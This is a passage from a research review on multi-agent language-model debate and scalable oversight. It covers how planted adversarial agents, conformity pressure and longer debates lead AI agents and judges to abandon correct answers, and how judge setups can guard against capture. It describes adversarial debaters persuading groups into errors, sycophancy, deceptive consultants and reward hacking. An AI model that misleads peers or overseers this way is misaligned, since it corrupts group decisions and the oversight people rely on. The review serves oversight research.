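| GPT-3.5 | 20 to 30 points lower |

GPT-4o agents agreed with the planted agent less as the debate went on, while agents from the other four models agreed with it more.

Groups of three are especially fragile because one vote is permanently wrong, so the majority is right only if both other agents are, and a single conversion can change the result. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by a similar proportion from round to round. The extra agents therefore outvoted the planted one more often without making anyone harder to persuade. Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds did not help, because agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Warning the agents that someone might try to mislead them helped some models but not others.

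Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report a similar loss of accuracy, again 10% to 40%, and an increase of more than 30% in agreement on wrong answers. More agents, more rounds and simple warnings again did not reliably protect the group. They also found that retrieved documents could make flawed arguments seem more credible even when retrieval was poor. A late entrant given the evidence without the discussion would therefore still need to check where that evidence came from. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found, with five small open models, that a separate judge is also vulnerable.

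Stubborn agents can also appear without anyone planting them. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three models that identify plant diseases from photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Even so, Qwen-VL attributed 324 of its own verdict changes to Grok's reasoning.

### Adding an honest agent from another model

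The most useful result for the proposed safeguard comes from Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. They ran five-round debates among three agents and looked at problems that all the honest agents first answered correctly. The table shows how often at least one of those agents ended with a wrong answer.

| Group | Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | GPT-4.1, science |
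|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest copies | 13.6% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Two honest copies and an adversarial copy | 30.8% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| One honest copy, an adversarial copy and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 6.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Replacing one honest copy with an honest agent from a different model lowered the losses in all three settings. On the mathematics problems, the losses for both models fell below those of a group with no adversary.

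Some of the improvement is automatic, because the last group contains one Llama agent that could be misled instead of two. If two Llama agents go wrong independently and at least one does so on 30.8% of problems, each goes wrong on about 17%. Replacing one of them with an agent that never made a mistake would therefore lower the rate to about 17%. The actual rate was 6.1%, so the new agent probably also helped the remaining Llama agent keep its answer. It is unclear whether it helped because it was different or because it was better at mathematics.

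The adversary made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 on mathematics. It led the honest agents into some errors, but it also stopped some debates in which they would have abandoned a correct answer.

Adding an agent can help or hurt a group, depending on whether the agent is honest. By the last round, the honest agents in an all-Llama group were right 42% of the time. The figure was 71% when the group included an honest gpt-oss-120b and 22% when it included an adversarial one. All the agents took part from the first round, so the study supports mixing models but doesn't test adding an agent late.

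### Public agreement and private dissent

A group can appear persuaded when most of its members still privately disagree. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated groups of 20 agents that discussed a policy, such as a neighbourhood ban on petrol leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the policy and four agents reasons to support it. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the opponents sounded neutral or supportive in the public discussion.

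The opponents' prompts also described the policy as popular and told them to fit in. With both removed, the rates were still 52% to 92%, which YS takes as evidence that conformity arises from the interaction itself. That conclusion seems too strong, because the prompts still described who had endorsed the policy and the supporters were still instructed to speak in its favour. The scoring was also crude, since it relied on keywords and counted neutral statements as conformity, though a comparison with human ratings for one model suggested that it underestimated conformity.

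In private after the discussion, agents from three models also underestimated opposition within the group, putting it at 42% to 66% on average when it was 80%.

After two rounds, a dissenter voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. With GPT-4o, public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios. This happened in at most 26% of scenarios with the other seven models, and never with Kimi K2.7. Mentioning that several others privately agreed made the dissenter more successful with two of the four models tested, raising the figure from 48% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. Announcing a poll in which 80% were opposed was less effective, with figures of 25% for GPT-4o and 36% for Llama 3.3 70B.

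Of these experiments, this one is the closest to late entry, because the dissenting message arrives after the group has formed a public position. But no version introduced the message at the start, so the results don't show whether it failed because it was late. They suggest that an organiser should ask every member privately, in a separate context, before concluding that a group agrees.

### Agreeable and independent-minded debaters

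If agents give way too easily, an organiser could instruct some of them to be less agreeable. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested this with eight prompts. These ranged from a "peacemaker" prompt, which told an agent to please the other agents even at the expense of accuracy, to a "troublemaker" prompt, which told it to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing. Unlike the planted stubborn agents, a troublemaker could still change its answer for a good reason.

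Without any such prompts, when two agents disagreed and one of them was right, the pair failed to agree on the right answer in 55% to 86% of cases. With three agents, the failure rate was 27% to 52%. Some of this difference comes from the starting position, since two of three agents may already hold the right answer, while only one agent in a divided pair does. Three copies of Qwen3 32B also reached 72.1% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.6% for two copies and 66.5% for one. Yao and colleagues did not compare this with a simple vote, so the gain may come from the third answer rather than the debate.

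Groups of peacemakers tended to do worst. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers because many of their best groups combined them, but the evidence is weak. For two copies of Qwen on commonsense questions, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all 45 combinations of prompts, and every combination did worse than one Qwen agent alone (85.5%). When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on those questions, two troublemakers did best. With so many combinations tested on the same questions, some will also look good by luck.

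The timing result is more relevant to adding fresh instances late. Agents were least sycophantic in the first round and became less willing to defend correct answers as the debate went on, so Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three rounds.

### Newcomers before and after the subgroup wins converts

None of these experiments varies when an honest newcomer arrives, so what follows is inference. The code review shows how quickly the task gets harder. Suppose that the sixth reviewer votes "unsafe" and keeps that answer:

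| When the sixth reviewer arrives | Votes for "unsafe" and "safe" | Reviewers it must win back for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has switched | 4 to 2 | None |
| After one has switched | 3 to 3 | One |
| After all three have switched | 1 to 5 | Three |

A newcomer that joins early only has to hold its position, and it may help the others hold theirs, as the honest gpt-oss-120b seems to have done for Llama. If it joins after all three reviewers have switched, it has to persuade every one who can still be persuaded. In Amayuelas and colleagues' debates, agents did not return to right answers they had given up, and a single late dissenter rarely moved YS's groups. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) likewise found that debates seldom overturned a wrong majority, although these reversals improved accuracy more than any other kind of change. A newcomer that reads the discussion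 before forming its own view would probably be persuaded too.

Several newcomers with answers already on record would have a better chance. In naming-game terms, they would be a committed minority promoting the original view. The number needed may depend on the model's leaning. Populations of Llama 3.1 returned to their favoured name without any help, and a group talked out of its model's usual answer might also be easy to win back. But if that usual answer is wrong, the same leaning would make it harder for a subgroup that is right to persuade the others.

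## Judges in debates between AI systems

The judge of a debate decides alone, whereas a newcomer to a captured group has to win votes back. Because the judge is already an outsider, it is unclear whether arriving late or seeing less of the debate would help it further.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate their proposal with two agents, Alice and Bob, who advise a person on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Because the judge's preference may change with each statement, the debate continues until one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure before then.

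Each debater attacks the other's last claim, so the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches something the judge can assess. The judge therefore doesn't need to hear everything about the two places.

The same method can settle questions that are too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and whether that number is prime.

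In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who checks one proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP. If the same judge instead hears a debate between two players who play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real models won't play perfectly.

The argument also depends on the honest debater being able to find and explain the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original version of debate could require an exponential number of steps from the honest side. It presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. In experiments with human debaters, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play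 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters arguing for the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that the honest side had no short way to refute.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In many experiments, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this comparison, using human judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

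Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For language-model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

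The advantage is smaller when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them. But on questions with no hidden text, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer directly. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it did worse after reading the debate than when it answered alone.

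That last result matters for late entry because a fresh instance is often a copy of the models whose discussion it judges. A copy gains no new ability from the debate, and it reads a capable argument for the wrong answer every time. The models tested are old, and a real discussion wouldn't always include a debater assigned to be wrong, but the result is still a reason to compare any judge with its own blind judgement.

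Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges were about as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When a second debater argued against the first, judges were much better at recognizing when the first had chosen wrongly, but slightly worse at recognizing when it had chosen correctly.

### When a critic helps

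Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, a critic, the same model as the proposer, also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong proposals. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

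| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
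| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 0.2 points lower (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain was only 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more text to read.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone, and if the judge treats its objections as claims to check. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's, so an organiser who already trusts the critic could use its verdict directly. The judge is more useful when nobody knows whether to trust the critic.

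For the code review, this suggests asking one instance to criticise the case for merging and another to judge. But if both are copies of the same model, the critic may have no advantage over the judge unless it has run a test or seen other evidence.

### Judges who already hold a view

Judges usually start with an opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Each participant judged whether specific claims were true and rated their confidence, then took part in three rounds with either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Participants could ask questions during the rounds and gave a verdict at the end.

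Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. These participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. For sceptics, the advantage of debate was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

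Recording a first judgement gave participants little protection against a single consultant. About half of those who had started out right switched to a wrong answer when a consultant argued for it. But discarding the debate and keeping everyone's first judgement would have lost the seven points that debate added.

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. Those instructed to take on the background and beliefs of particular participants were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a persona. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved from 41% to 58% through debate, but the weaker AI judges showed no such improvement.

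A well-founded initial view can protect people from false claims. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. But high confidence was a poor sign that someone was right, because 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

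### What a judge can check

A judge given time to investigate may still miss a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 difficult questions on law, surgery and an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when that answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

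The participants' final answers were right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Half the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, which did not help. The setup was consultancy rather than debate, and the participants weren't experts, but the result shows that a blind first answer and some checking may not be enough.

A judge with time for only a few checks can also choose the wrong ones. It might confirm that the login code passes its existing tests when the dispute is about an attack that those tests don't cover. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two sides work together to reduce their dispute to simple points that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

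Debaters' confidence is a poor substitute for such checks. In a small test with five models, *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked debaters how likely they were to win. Their average estimate rose from 50% before the debate's later rounds to 59% at the end, even though only one side could win. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) instead measured confidence from the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words while debating how to score essays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.80 at detecting seriously flawed reasoning by the agent that argued first, but 0.63 for its critic. Confidence would therefore be less useful to a judge in deciding whether an objection is sound, which is where the judge most needs help.

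### How the length of a debate affects the verdict

In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of debate rounds changes a judge's verdict. They used 600 factual questions, each paired with a passage. Half of the passages were correct, and the other half contained a wrong answer, such as a changed year. One debater defended the passage's answer, and the other defended the answer the model gave from memory. After one, three or five rounds, a judge, which was a copy of the same model, read the question, the passage and the whole transcript.

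The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

| Model | Correct passage: 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Misleading passage: 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 83 | 90 | 24 | 14 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 46 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 56 | 95 | 97 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62 | 99 | 99 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 92 | 93 | 36 | 28 | 26 |

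Longer debates made judges trust the passage more, whether or not it was misleading. With misleading passages, accuracy fell steadily for four of the five models, while GPT-3.5 recovered slightly after three rounds. Small errors misled judges the most. On the passages with the smallest changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 47% after one round to 3% after five.

Whether the extra rounds are worthwhile depends on how often the passage is wrong. If they add *g* points with correct passages and cost *l* points with misleading ones, they lower overall accuracy when the share of misleading passages exceeds

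*g* / (*g* + *l*)

When debates are extended from one round to five, this share is about 68% for GPT-4o and 59% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Longer debates are therefore better on most mixtures of questions but worse when the material is usually misleading, which is when a safeguard against capture matters most.

On the questions with misleading passages, Sonnet would have been right 48% of the time from memory alone, about twice its accuracy after five rounds of debate. Debate did not clearly help overall either. Across all questions, Sonnet was right 71% of the time when it read the passage and answered without a debate, compared with at most 64% after one.

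These judges read the transcript only at the end, so the study is about transcript length rather than following a debate live. It is still relevant to a judge who follows every round, because that judge has read the same text by round five. A judge added late who reads the full transcript is no better protected, since it reads all five rounds at once.

Other results on debate length are mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges got worse after that. In *MADRAG* (2026), a system for scoring essays, a second round sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores. In *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), a system for detecting false news stories, four rounds worked best for very short texts and five for slightly longer ones.

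Weaker judges may also gain more from extra turns if the debaters are trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on a judge's verdicts. With an extra turn for the first debater to answer its critic, a weakened judge nearly matched the results of a normal judge given only the argument and the criticism.

### Four arrangements for the judge

A judge can follow a debate throughout or come in at the end and read the full transcript. Khan and colleagues compared judges who read a finished debate with judges who followed it and could comment after each round. Human judges were equally accurate either way. Language-model judges did worse on debates in which a model had commented as the judge.

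That comparison mixes the effect of following a debate with the effect of intervening in it. No experiment here tests a judge who follows silently. A language model that follows silently should reach the same result as one that reads the transcript at the end, unless it writes something during the debate that stays in its context, such as a provisional verdict.

A third arrangement shows the judge only the evidence and the final arguments. Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges were most accurate when they saw only verified quotes from the story, less accurate when they also saw the debaters' arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the arguments. In Kenton and colleagues' study, judges did best when they could read the source text. Both results suggest that evidence helps judges more than arguments do, at least where the evidence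 is short enough to read and contains the answer.

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge in a different way. The system looks for wrong medical terms in clinical notes. The judge sees only two experts' arguments and passages from medical reference sites, never the note itself, so that it won't form its own bias from the note. The best version of the whole system was right 69% of the time, but that figure doesn't show what the restriction contributed. The restriction also makes the judge depend on the experts to report the note accurately, which would be risky after a capture.

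Elasky and colleagues showed judges only the opening arguments. In the successful pairings, the verdicts matched those after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. None of these studies tested the closing arguments on their own. If an organiser has to shorten a transcript, the opening arguments therefore seem safer to keep, and they are also made before a group has had time to converge.

In the fourth arrangement, the judge records a blind judgement before reading the debate. Rahman et al. and Recchia et al. both used this with people, but every participant recorded a first judgement, so neither study can show whether doing so made the final verdict better or worse. For language models, the closest evidence is from the conformity experiments, where most models were harder to sway when they could see their own earlier answer. Nobody appears to have compared all four arrangements on the same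 debates.

The blind judgement preserves information for the organiser, even if it doesn't protect the judge. Shu studied a panel of seven model judges that discussed their verdicts. Excluding one whose answers were often unreadable, the judges were unanimous in 55% of cases before the discussion and in 95% after one round. Accuracy barely changed, but every wrong decision became unanimous, so disagreement no longer warned of errors. About 80% of the increase in unanimity also occurred when the judges reconsidered without seeing one another's views. First verdicts are therefore worth recording before anyone asks the judges to reconsider.

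Shu also measured the effect of replacing one judge's vote with a verification vote at different points. The replacement corrected some decisions when made before the discussion, but none when made after any later round. This comes close to a test of timing, but it covers only the effect on the vote count, because the panel never read the replacement vote and could not respond to it.

### What a late judge may miss

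The main objection to keeping a judge away from the exchange is that the judge may miss the refutations that make debate informative. In the holiday example, a judge who saw only the opening answers would choose Bali without knowing about the passport. One who saw only Bob's last statement would learn that a passport service takes two weeks, but not why that mattered. In the code review, a judge who saw only the final comments could miss a reviewer's demonstration that the suspected attack can't work, and so reject a sound change.

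A judge that wasn't present for the debate can still get the refutations from a transcript or a file of the evidence. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this file can be short, since the first criticism provided almost all of the benefit. But it has to include both sides. When *MADRAG*'s judge read only the sceptic's arguments, its scores were almost unrelated to the reference scores.

Anything the judge reads can also bias it. A single shared message misled whole panels of safety reviewers, and an uninformative earlier score can still lower the next one. If the judge records a verdict before reading the file, the organiser can see whether the file changed it. If it did, the organiser can ask the judge which piece of evidence made the difference, and someone can check that evidence, although models don't always report accurately what influenced them.

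If the two insistent reviewers won by repetition, the transcript may contain three early doubts that nobody answered. A judge who reads all of it would then learn little about whether the code is safe, and the organiser would need a new critic or a new test.
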